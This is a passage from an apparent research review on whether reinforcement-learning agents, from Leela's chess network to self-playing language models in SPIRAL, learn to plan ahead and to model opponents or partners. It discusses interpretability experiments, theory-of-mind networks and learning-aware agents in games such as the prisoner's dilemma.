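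One possible explanation is that the replies in these puzzles are too obvious to need much computation. The researchers chose puzzles with obvious replies, and Cruz says this was to keep the opponent's choices from complicating the analysis. When Black has only one legal reply, the network can learn to go straight from the sacrifice to the open file. Cruz dropped this requirement for the seven-move puzzles, and replies still had no clear role. But a winning combination usually works because it leaves the opponent little choice, so most of those replies were probably still close to forced.

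The method may also be unsuited to finding replies. Suppose Black has two replies, one that leaves White ahead by 3 points and one that leaves White ahead by 5. A competent opponent picks the first, so White's move is worth

min(3, 5) = 3.

If an experimenter deletes the first reply from the network's calculation, White's move appears to be worth 5. Hiding the opponent's best reply therefore makes the player's move look better, and hiding the player's own follow-up makes it look worse. Jenner and colleagues make a similar point when they note that suppressing the best reply does not reduce the quality of the first move. Patching can also add information, so an altered board that gave Black a new defence could still lower the move's score. But that defence would often land on one of the "other" squares, and even the most damaging of those had a modest effect on average.

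The network may also store replies somewhere else. In most of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, so patching that square cannot separate the effects of the two moves. Information about a reply could be on the square where the replying piece starts, but Cruz found no significant effect of starting squares in the three-move puzzles tested. The information could also be spread over many squares, and overwriting one at a time would then miss it.

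Lin and colleagues found one form that this information takes. They broke the newer network down into thousands of components, called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable fact about the board. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Black's knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from guarding that pawn. One feature marks the squares that the rook guards along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, so that the pawn appeared to be protected, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

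That is a drop of about 1.4 in log odds, not far below the average effect of the player's own follow-up square. The edit gave Black an imaginary recapture, and the network became much less likely to take the pawn. The opponent's possible replies can therefore affect Leela's choice, and adding a reply tests this better than removing one. But this is a single position that the researchers selected. The feature also represents what Black's rook can do on the current board, which the network could detect without predicting Black's move.

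Their other examples fit this reading. In a mate in two that uses the same knight and rook moves as Jenner and colleagues' puzzle, they highlight the pawn's control of g6 and the rook's attack from h4. Both are facts about what pieces can do, not about the board after the pawn has captured. Another feature tends to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate, and in one game the network used a knight to block a mating threat. The researchers suggest that in a harder position the network considers a plausible reply by Black's queen, but a single case is hard to interpret.

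Overall, the evidence best fits a network that follows its own possible moves over a map of what the opponent's pieces attack and defend. Such a network represents the opponent as part of the board, like the walls in Sokoban. This works well when replies are forced but may fail when the opponent has a real choice. It is also less than we would expect if adaptive opponents teach a learner to think through their decisions.

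Positions where Black has two serious replies would be a better test. If one reply leaves White ahead by 3 and the other by 5, the output of a network that accounts for Black's choice should change when an experimenter raises the first outcome from 3 to 4. Raising the second from 5 to 9 should have no effect, because Black would still choose the first reply. If a network only adds up threats and opportunities, its output would probably change in both cases.

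### Winning moves that the network discards

Even clear evidence of lookahead does not establish which move the network will play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by reading out Leela's preferred move after every layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained to the network's normal output step. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the winning move ranked first after an intermediate layer but lost that rank in later layers.

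Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In one forgotten puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice reached 88% in a middle layer and ended at 12%, behind two quieter rook moves. Sacrifices occur in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaces the winning move with one that neither captures nor gives check. The second-to-last layer and the final output differ in opposite directions for the two groups:

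| Probability of the winning move | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| After the second-to-last layer (median) | 47% | 26% |
| Final output (median) | 80% | 16% |

A middle layer could rank the right move first by luck, because the early layers favour captures and checks, which are often the answers to puzzles. In a mate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice, the winning move already has a probability of 63% after the first layer, which is too early for much lookahead. Policies read from the middle layers also play weakly, with ratings of around 1,000 to 1,100 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

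Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They then took puzzles in which patching indicated lookahead and the right move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection from the follow-up to the first move removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Lookahead thus works much as usual in forgotten puzzles, but for most of them the experiment does not prove that the winning move ranked first because of it.

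To find out what overrides the winning move, the researchers measured how much each layer favours safe play. They used scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish for properties such as king safety and the threats that each side makes. If c(s) is the score of position s, and s_m is the position after move m, a layer's preference for that property is

Σ_m π(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 70% and improves king safety by 10 points, while a sacrifice has 30% and reduces it by 40. The layer's preference is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so on balance it favours a less safe king. The late layers moved towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

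The researchers then calculated which change in the network's activations would most strengthen each preference, and pushed the activations in the opposite direction. With the most effective push, the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the push's direction or strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

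This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But the push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Most of the forgotten puzzles require sacrifices, so a general preference for risky moves would recover many of them even without lookahead. The final layer's caution also helps on other puzzles, since choosing moves from the second-to-last layer instead would recover about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but lose about 5,500 of the solved ones.

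Leela can miss a mate in two even when its lookahead mechanism raises the probability of the right move, because other parts of the network outweigh that effect. Finding the mechanism is therefore not enough to predict that Leela will play the winning move, and a missed mate does not show that it cannot look two moves ahead. Showing that a mechanism affects behaviour also requires measuring how often it decides the outcome, preferably in situations chosen without regard to whether the agent succeeds.

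### Lookahead learned from a search

Leela's training makes it a poor test of whether opponents evoke planning. The Sokoban agents learned to plan from reward alone, but Leela's network learned to choose moves from the results of an explicit search. For each possible move a, the search keeps the network's probability P(a), the number of visits so far N(a), and the average value Q(a) of the positions examined after that move. It repeatedly follows the move with the highest

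Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ_b N(b)) / (1 + N(a)),

where c controls how much it explores. Moves that have led to good positions get more visits, as do moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. The search applies the same rule to the opponent's turns. When it passes a value back up the line, it reverses the sign at every turn, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

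Training pushes the network's probability for each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. If 720 of 800 visits go to a sacrifice, the target probability for the sacrifice is 90%. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches by an earlier Leela model. Those searches looked ahead through both players' moves, and the network had to approximate their results in a single pass. Its lookahead may be a compressed version of that search and owe little to the experience of facing an opponent.

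The network cannot have copied the search step by step, because it was trained only on the final visit counts, not on the lines of play that produced them. The weak role of the opponent's replies also suggests that it learned a shortcut, since the search examines those replies as thoroughly as the player's own moves. But training the network to match the results of a search encouraged it to look ahead. Training on the results of a search through a one-player puzzle might have done the same.

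To check whether these training answers caused the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles. On average, 93% of its visits went to the winning move, so the fault lies in what the network learned rather than in the training answers. Leela's ordinary search also corrects most of the errors, finding the winning move in 54% of forgotten puzzles after examining 8 positions and in 99% after 2,048. It can do so because the network usually evaluates a winning position correctly once the search reaches it, whereas the Go programs beaten by ring attacks evaluated the positions themselves incorrectly.

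Studies of other game networks have not yet separated the effects of search from those of opponents. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on the design that Leela now uses, also describes networks called MAIA-3 that predict human moves, and reports the best results so far on that task. Imitating people would remove the engine's search from training, but human players look ahead too. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied another network and found that the attention heads most important for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, lie in deeper layers at higher skill levels. Stronger play may need more steps of computation, but a fork is visible after a single move. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that read out the layers of the Go network Leela Zero, but it measured only how far each layer's output diverged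 from the final one.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of Leela's network through self-play, one on the search's visit counts and the other only on wins and losses, until they solved similar puzzles equally well. They could then overwrite each network's activations at the square where the follow-up move lands. If this affected only the copy trained on visit counts, the search would be the likely source of the lookahead. A similar effect in both would show that an adversarial game can produce lookahead without a search to learn from.

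## Can agents adapt to unfamiliar opponents and to opponents that learn?

The chess network in these studies would play the same moves against a beginner and a grandmaster, because its only input is the board. An agent with a usable opponent model should be able to adjust to an unfamiliar opponent within a game. If the opponent is learning, the agent should also anticipate how that opponent will change. Researchers have tried building both abilities into agents, and the resulting improvement roughly measures how much agents fail to learn from reward alone.

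### A network that watches other agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents it had never met. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the human ability to attribute desires, beliefs and intentions to others. ToMnet has three parts:

- The character net turns recordings of an agent's past games into a short list of numbers.
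- The mental state net does the same for the current game so far.
- The prediction net combines both lists with the present state of the game and predicts the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

ToMnet learned from 120 agents that each walked alone around an 11 × 11 grid. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. After training, ToMnet could tell the three kinds apart among 120 new agents. It also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, which followed walls in opposite directions.

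The best-known result is a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child watches Sally put an object away and Anne move it while Sally is out of the room. The child passes by predicting that Sally will look in the old place. On the grid, the test went as follows:

1. An agent that sees only the 5 × 5 area around it passes its favourite object.
2. Before it can collect the object, it has to walk to another square.
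3. When it gets there, the objects on the grid sometimes swap places.
4. If the agent can see that its favourite has moved, it becomes much less likely to turn back. If the swap happens out of sight, it turns back as before.

ToMnet receives the whole grid, including swaps that the agent misses, and it predicted both reactions, although its predictions changed less sharply at the limit of the agent's sight than they should have. A short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated the test with a variant of the network and attributed the success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which was false-belief scenarios. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rabinowitz and colleagues got qualitatively the same result from a network trained without any swaps. To pass, the network must base its prediction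 on where the object was when the agent saw it and ignore where the object is now. It could learn this as a regularity in how agents move, so the test does not show whether it represents beliefs in any richer sense.

ToMnet also observes agents without playing, and it is trained to predict their behaviour rather than to earn reward. It shows that a network can learn a good deal about agents by watching them, but not that an agent playing for reward would learn this too.

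### What a built-in model adds

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a model of this kind inside a player. Their method, LIAM, has a recurrent encoder that turns the agent's own observations and actions into a list of numbers z_t, which the policy receives along with the current observation. During training, a second network called a decoder tries to reconstruct what the co-player saw and did from z_t alone. The two networks learn together by minimising

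L = (1/H) Σ_t [ (ô(z_t) − o_t)² − log p̂(a_t | z_t) ],

where H is the length of the game, o_t and a_t are the co-player's observation and action, ô is the decoder's guess at the observation, and p̂ is the probability it gives to the action. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder or the co-player's data.

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a plain recurrent agent that receives the same observations during play and a privileged agent that receives the co-player's observations and actions. Co-players came from a set of ten fixed policies in each of three games: a navigation task with messages, a food-collecting task, and a chase in which the agent is the prey. The researchers report returns as learning curves, without numerical values. In all three games, LIAM's final returns were closer to the privileged agent's than to the plain agent's.

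LIAM and the plain agent have the same information during play, so the plain agent could in principle have worked out everything that LIAM's encoder did. It did not learn all it could, even though it had a memory, played with varied co-players and was rewarded for using what it knew about them. This counts against the idea that these conditions reliably produce a good opponent model.

But LIAM also learned from data that the plain agent never saw. In the navigation task, a variant that reconstructed only the agent's own action and next observation did worst of the versions tested, so training to predict was not enough without the co-player's data. Training lasted 10 million steps in two of the games and 40 million in the third. The gap therefore reflects what the plain agent had not learned from reward in that time, and longer training might have narrowed it.

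More recent work makes the source of such gains less clear. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that what an agent should predict depends on the game. Their system, MIX, has four encoders, which predict the opponents' actions, the opponents' observations, future states of the game and the agent's own future rewards. A further layer learns how to weight them. In results again shown as curves, MIX matched or beat LIAM and two other methods in most settings, and its lead tended to grow as the opponents became more varied. In a chase game where the agent saw only part of the arena, one of the other methods, which predicts future states, did worse than an agent with no opponent model.

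The agent with no opponent model also has no memory, so MIX's lead over it does not separate the benefit of modelling from the benefit of memory. MIX also beat a recurrent agent that makes all four predictions with one encoder. Comparing MIX with a recurrent agent trained only on reward would show what such an agent misses, but the researchers did not test one.

In the football experiment, all six opponents run the same built-in program and MIX still did best, which suggests that part of the gain doesn't come from telling opponents apart. In the other three games, a linear probe identified the opponent from MIX's internal activations more accurately than a probe on an untrained encoder did. Even the encoder that predicts only the agent's own future rewards contained information about the opponent's identity. This fits the earlier suggestion that estimating future reward can be enough to make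 a network encode facts about its opponents.

### One generalist or several specialists

An agent that meets many partners can fail to learn to tell them apart. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) attribute this to agents settling on a compromise, a single policy that works tolerably with everyone. They illustrate the problem with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, scoring 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0 points. He then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, which is one of the 24 ways to match four numbers to four signals.

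Bob could do well with any Alice who sticks to such a code. He would pass the first time he sees each of three signals, remember what they meant, and work out the fourth by elimination. He would pass at most three times, so he would score at least 13 out of 16. But a Bob who has not yet learned to use his memory guesses right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average. Early in training, he therefore learns to pass, and may never discover that he could learn the code. In the experiment, a single Bob trained with every Alice did well when there were few of them but struggled as their number grew.

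Ni and colleagues' remedy is to train several specialists and choose between them. They tested it in Overcooked:

1. Train ten partners with different extra rewards, so that they cook in different ways.
2. Group the partners according to how well they work with one another's teammates.
3. Train one specialist agent for each group.
4. Train one recurrent network per group, and another on all groups together, to predict a partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion.
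5. During play, use the specialist whose group network agrees best with the general network about what the partner will do next.

With unfamiliar partners, this system matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool in six of seven kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, enlarging the pool from 5 to 75 partners helped the specialists more than it helped the single agent.

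The system infers something about its partner and then uses a stored response, so the two methods can work together. The inference can be simple. The network normally chooses among 44 high-level intentions, but performance was only slightly worse when it predicted the game's six basic actions instead.

### Anticipating an opponent's next learning step

The co-players discussed so far keep the same policy throughout a game. An opponent that learns is harder to handle because its changes depend partly on what the agent does. Foerster and colleagues introduced learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) in 2018 to take this into account. An ordinary learner changes its policy to do better against the opponent's current policy, while a LOLA agent does so against the policy the opponent will have after its next learning step, as described in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware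 policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024).

The chase game shows the difference if we reduce it to one choice of exit. The chaser goes left with probability p and the runner with probability q. The chaser gets 1 point if they choose the same exit and −1 if they don't, and the runner gets the opposite. The chaser's average score is

V(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

An ordinary chaser moves p in the direction of the slope of V, which is 2(2q − 1). The runner does the same for its own score, so with a step size of α its new probability will be q′ = q − 2α(2p − 1). LOLA puts q′ into the chaser's score before taking the slope:

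V(p, q′) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) − 4α(2p − 1)²,

which has the slope 2(2q − 1) − 16α(2p − 1). The extra term always pulls the chaser towards p = 0.5, because the more predictable the chaser is, the faster the runner learns to avoid it.

Suppose p = 0.7, q = 0.6 and both players use a step size of 0.1. The ordinary slope is 0.4, so an ordinary chaser goes left more often, while the LOLA slope is 0.4 − 0.64 = −0.24, so a LOLA chaser goes left less often.

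| Chaser's update | New p | Score before the runner learns | Score after the runner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary | 0.740 | 0.096 | 0.004 |
| LOLA | 0.676 | 0.070 | 0.021 |

The LOLA chaser gives up a little now and does better once the runner has adjusted.

All of this anticipation happens in the training rule. The trained policy is a single probability, with no model of the runner and no planning. LOLA also needs access to the opponent's parameters and assumes that the opponent uses a particular learning rule. Because engineers built the anticipation in, LOLA provides little evidence about whether agents learn to anticipate by themselves.

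### Reading a co-player's learning from its history

Researchers mostly use the prisoner's dilemma to study opponents that learn. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other player 2, so both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2.

In a single round, defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does. A LOLA agent can't change that, so the opponent's next learning step will be towards defection. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on the other's last one, which gives it some influence over what the other learns.

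Suppose a player uses what game theorists call an extortion strategy, cooperating 70% of the time after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point and gets back 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average. An opponent that learns from reward will therefore come to cooperate in every round, earning 0.4 per round while the first player earns 1.3.

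Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to influence learners in this way without telling them how the learners learn. A naive learner repeatedly plays a batch of games and then updates its weights. The agent's recurrent network retains information from all the earlier games, including traces of how the other player has changed. The researchers trained the agent to maximise its total reward across the series.

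The difficult part is giving each action the right credit. If a naive learner updates on 100 parallel games, one cooperative move in one game changes the update by only about a hundredth, but that small change then affects all 100 games in the next batch. With B parallel games, the method credits each action with

(1/B) × (reward still to come in this game) + (1/B) × (reward in all B games of later batches),

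and then adds up the contributions of all the games. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the current game, and in the same experiment their agents ended up defecting.

The trained agents extorted naive learners by defecting little at first and exploiting their cooperation later in the series of games. Two agents that had learned extortion then became cooperative when they trained against each other, because each rewarded the other for cooperating. Learning-aware agents also cooperated with one another in groups that included naive learners. In groups without naive learners, they all defected, because no agent was visibly learning from one game to the next.

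The same analysis explains when LOLA produces cooperation. LOLA agents cooperate if they look a few learning steps ahead, but if they look 20 steps ahead, they treat each other as naive learners, both try extortion, and both earn little.

The method also worked in a game where two players eat apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. The players can temporarily freeze each other. Agents using the method got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, and shared the work more fairly with agents like themselves.

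### Cooperation without a special update

Meulemans and colleagues still chose which agents were naive and which were learning-aware. Weis and colleagues removed that division. Their agents play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, half against another learning agent and half against players with fixed random strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody tells the agents which kind of player they face.

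One of the two training methods is model-free and uses a recurrent network that takes both players' past moves as input. The other trains a network to predict the whole course of the game, including the co-player's moves. Before each move, it uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and multiplies the probability of each action by exp(0.01 × Q), where Q is the action's average simulated reward. If cooperation averages 10 points more than defection in the simulations, the odds of cooperating rise by only about 11%. Planning has little effect on any single move, but the network is retrained on the improved play in each of 30 phases, so small changes can add up.

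Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with each other, in ten runs of each experiment. Built-in lookahead was therefore not necessary. Two changes to the set-up led to defection instead:

- **Naming the co-player.** The agent received a fixed player's five probabilities at the start of the game, or a marker if it faced another learner.
- **Removing the fixed players.** The agent trained only against another learner. For the predictive agents, this also meant replacing the games they had first learned from with random moves.

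Weis and colleagues then studied the process in stages. An agent trained only against fixed players learned to find a good response to each one during the game. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. The new agent earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with the model-free one, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When two such extortionists trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, although some of the model-free pairs later went back to defecting.

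In the first of these steps, the agents learned to adjust to their co-players without ever having met one that adapted, which suggests that adaptive opponents may not be what pushes a learner to model others. Training with varied co-players was enough, as it would be in a single-agent task where a hidden property of the environment changed from game to game. Training against a single adapting co-player, by contrast, produced only defection.

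The result of identifying the co-player to the agents is harder to interpret. Agents cooperate only if they have to find out during play whom they face. But an agent that knows from the start can keep one policy for fixed players and another for learners, which puts it in much the same position as an agent that trains only with learners. The experiment does not show how the successful agents find out whom they face.

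### Inference or a stored response

An agent that adapts within a game may be working out how its co-player behaves, or it may just keep using whichever of a few stored routines has recently earned the most reward, which would not require an opponent model. The Overcooked agent, for example, might simply reassign its partner whenever soup production drops.

Recent reward can't explain how LIAM adapted, because none of the agents in that study received their rewards as an input. In the navigation task, each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. The reward depends on the distance to the right landmark, so an agent that saw its rewards could work out its colour by moving around. LIAM had to rely on its partner's messages and movements, and after ten steps its decoder predicted the right colour more than 90% of the time. In one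 game, the agent set off towards the blue landmark, then exchanged more messages and went to the correct one, which was red. The agent inferred its colour from its partner's behaviour, but engineers had built in the module that made this possible.

The model-free agents of Weis and colleagues are more interesting, because nobody trained them to predict their co-players' moves. But in the prisoner's dilemma the two players' moves determine the reward exactly, so an agent that remembers either the moves or the reward also knows the other. A simple rule could explain much of what these agents do: cooperate for a few rounds, defect for a few rounds, then continue with whichever earned more reward.

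An experimenter could expose that rule with a co-player that cooperates only if, in the previous round, it defected and the agent cooperated. Against this player, always cooperating earns −1 and 1 in turn, which averages 0, the same as always defecting. The best response is to cooperate when the player is about to defect and defect when it is about to cooperate, which earns −1 and 2 in turn and averages 0.5. An agent that only compares always cooperating with always defecting would never find this response. Some of the random players in training are nearly like this one, so the experimenter would have to leave them out of training to make sure the agent had not stored the alternating routine as well.

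Most tests with "unseen" opponents do not take that precaution. In Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues' version of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the opponents' possible strategies fall into six regions, each with a single winning counter-strategy. The six training opponents cover all six regions, and so do the six unseen ones, so an agent could beat every unseen opponent with a response it already knew. Alice and Bob's game would allow a stricter test, in which Bob trains with 20 of the 24 codes and then meets the other four. If he learns what each signal means, he should have no trouble with the new codes, but if he picks from 20 stored codes, he will keep making mistakes.

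Poker can also separate reward from evidence about the opponent, because luck comes between them. Suppose the agent holds the Queen and passes, and the opponent bets. The opponent has the King or the Jack, always bets with the King, and bluffs with the Jack with probability η. Folding costs 1 point, while calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for an average of

2(η − 1)/(1 + η).

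This is better than folding if η is more than 1/3. Against an opponent that bluffs 60% of the time, calling loses 0.5 on average, half as much as folding, but the agent still loses nearly two out of three hands that it calls. After a few unlucky calls, an agent that follows recent reward will return to folding. In this version of the game, players see the opponent's card after every hand, so an agent that keeps track of the bluffs should keep calling. Researchers could compare games in which the opponent had bluffed equally often but the agent had won different amounts. If the agent's next decision depends on the bluffs and not on the winnings, it is modelling the opponent.

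Opponents that learn need a different test. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues first encourage a naive learner to cooperate and later exploit it. They may be anticipating how the learner will change, or they may have learned a fixed schedule of cooperating early and exploiting late, since the learners they trained with all learn in the same general way and the series always has the same length. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could stop the learner's updates halfway through the series, leaving its current policy in place. An agent that tracks the other player's learning should detect that its cooperation no longer has any effect and start exploiting the learner sooner, while an agent that follows a fixed schedule would behave as before.

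## Planning in agents trained with others and in agents trained alone

The best evidence of planning comes from an agent that plays alone. Agents trained with others often carry information about their co-players, but the chess network is the only one of them that has also shown clear signs of lookahead.

| Agent | Training setting | What researchers decoded | Effect of intervening | How far ahead | Algorithm known? | Do co-players' choices enter the plan? |
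|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent | Alone | Routes of the agent and the boxes | Edits moved it onto a longer route | Rest of the level | Mostly, for single routes | No co-players |
| Bush and colleagues' Mini PacMan agent | Alone, with scripted ghosts | Its own path, rather poorly | None reported | 16 steps | No | Not tested |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues' ForageWorld agent | Alone, with scripted predators | Its own position, after extra training to report it | None in the main experiments | 50 to 100 steps | No | Not tested |
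| Matiisen and colleagues' landmark agents | With two learning partners | Partners' destinations | None reported | Up to 25 steps | No | Weak signs at most |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues' Overcooked agent | With varied frozen partners | Partner's speed at each job | None in the network | No future event decoded | No | Not tested |
| Cao's corridor agents | With a copy of itself | Partner's goal | Route did not change | Rest of the game | No | No sign of it |
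| Zhang, Phi and colleagues' chaser | Against a learning explorer | Whether the explorer approaches or escapes | Removing shared activity weakened the chase | Present only | No | Not tested |
| Jaderberg and colleagues' flag players | Population of 30 | Flags, bases and players | None reported | 1.3 seconds | No | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues' footballers | Populations of 16 | Who is near the ball or on the ground | Moving players on the pitch changed actions | Some later events | No | Not tested |
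| OpenAI Five | Self-play | Buildings each team will destroy | None reported | 30 to 90 seconds | No | Forecasts exist, use not tested |
| Leela | Results of a search through chess positions | Squares of later moves | Overwriting a later move's square weakened the winning move | Up to seven moves, four its own | Partly | Mainly as threats on the board |

The agents in the table differ in too many ways for us to safely conclude that hard tasks produce planning without other agents present, although the table seems to support that view at first.

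### Why the raw comparison misleads

Clear evidence of planning is more closely associated with a particular kind of network than with whether the agent trained alone. The Sokoban agent, which trained alone, and Leela, which learned from two-player games, both store information square by square and update it many times before each move. The Overcooked agent updates a single list of numbers once per step. If it doesn't plan, the reason could be its partners, its task or its network.

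The agents also differ in how much they can see. The Sokoban agent and Leela see the whole board, while the Capture the Flag agents see only their own screens and OpenAI Five sees little of what the enemy is doing. An agent with a restricted view needs much of its memory to keep track of things it can no longer see. It may also gain less from a long plan, because something out of view can disrupt the plan.

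Much of the evidence from solo agents comes from one puzzle, Sokoban. Its levels vary, but a push always has the same effect, so training can encode that effect in the network's weights. An agent that met new rules in every game would have to discover them before it could plan with them. The Sokoban results therefore provide little evidence about agents that face many tasks with different rules.

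Grids also make plans easy to look for. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could look for a plan one square at a time. A plan in Dota 2 might involve a feint, a retreat and an attack elsewhere, and it is much less obvious which facts to probe for. For seven of the eleven agents, the main experiments did not intervene on the network's activations. Most gaps in the table reflect missing experiments rather than negative results.

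Researchers who study solo agents mostly probe for the agent's own future path, while those who study groups mostly probe for facts about other players. So an agent trained to play team football might have a detailed plan for its own run that nobody has probed for.

Even the distances in the table are hard to compare. OpenAI Five's 90 seconds is 675 actions, far more than any other agent's horizon. But its decoders predicted events, and an agent can predict events without choosing between courses of action.

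### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

An older project allows a fairer comparison, because one team trained a solo agent and a partly cooperative one in the same simulated world. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a 3D world that can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. A task combines a landscape, a goal, possibly a co-player, and rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and new objects appear. The agent often can't see some of the rules and has to discover them by experiment.

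The agent gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from what it remembers.

In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. The agent tries different combinations in its first trials. Once it finds the right one, it collects those objects more directly and combines them sooner. After eight trials, it does nearly as well as a version with further training on the test tasks. More trials improved the solo agent's score on over 80% of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

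This shows rapid learning, but it is weaker evidence of planning, because an agent can try combinations and repeat whichever one worked without predicting any consequences. The agent also failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training. A planner with a model of how objects push one another might have found the solution anyway, although it would first have had to consider using the object that way.

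The cooperative version trained on a mixture of solo tasks and tasks in which two players share a goal. Given more trials, pairs of copies learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall. On 216 tasks that one player can solve alone, two copies also scored much higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random. Bauer and colleagues treat the random partner as a stand-in for playing alone, but such a partner could get in the way or set off a rule that removes an object the agent needs, so a partner that stood still would be a better control.

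Comparing the two versions does not establish whether training with partners encourages planning. The solo agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps, while the cooperative one had 533 million and trained for 70 billion. Their training tasks also came from different pools. The researchers warn against comparing results across their experiments.

In one of the project's controlled comparisons, a plain recurrent network adapted much less than a transformer of the same total size on the same tasks. Adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network look back at stored activations, closed most of the gap. Someone comparing a recurrent agent trained with partners to a transformer trained alone could easily mistake this effect of architecture for an effect of training with partners.

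Little is known about how the agent works inside. It is not model-free in the sense used here, because it includes a network that predicts rewards, future returns and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead. Four steps last about half a second, so those predictions cannot cover a whole trial. The agent's much longer memory might hold a plan, but the main experiments measure scores and movements and do not probe or edit that memory. They therefore do not show whether the agent stores guesses about hidden rules, compares possible routes or represents what its partner will do.

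### Language models that play against themselves

*SPIRAL* compares different kinds of opponent more directly. It trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game, with one model playing both sides. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The researchers then gave it eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table gives the average scores.

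| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation for every model. It helped most with models that had not learned to follow instructions or reason at length, and added only 1.4 to 2 points for the two that had.

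The researchers also trained models against opponents that never improved. Training collapsed against opponents that played randomly. Against fixed language models, progress levelled off after early gains, which the researchers take as evidence that opponents need to adapt.

Part of the advantage may have a simpler cause. The training rule scales each update by the advantage

A = R − b,

where R is the result of the game and b is the running average result for that game and role. A model that loses every game has R = −1, and b also approaches −1, so A approaches zero and the model learns almost nothing. Against the Gemini model used as a fixed opponent, the learner was still winning no games at step 16. In self-play it wins about half its games, so b stays near 0 and A is close to 1 or −1. Puzzles of suitable difficulty could provide the same benefit without an opponent.

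That can't explain the later levelling off, because by step 384 the model was winning 62.5% of its games against Gemini and still had plenty to learn from. But it had played against only one opponent, while the self-play model had played against a slightly different version of itself at each step. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of an opponent that adapts from the effect of playing varied opponents.

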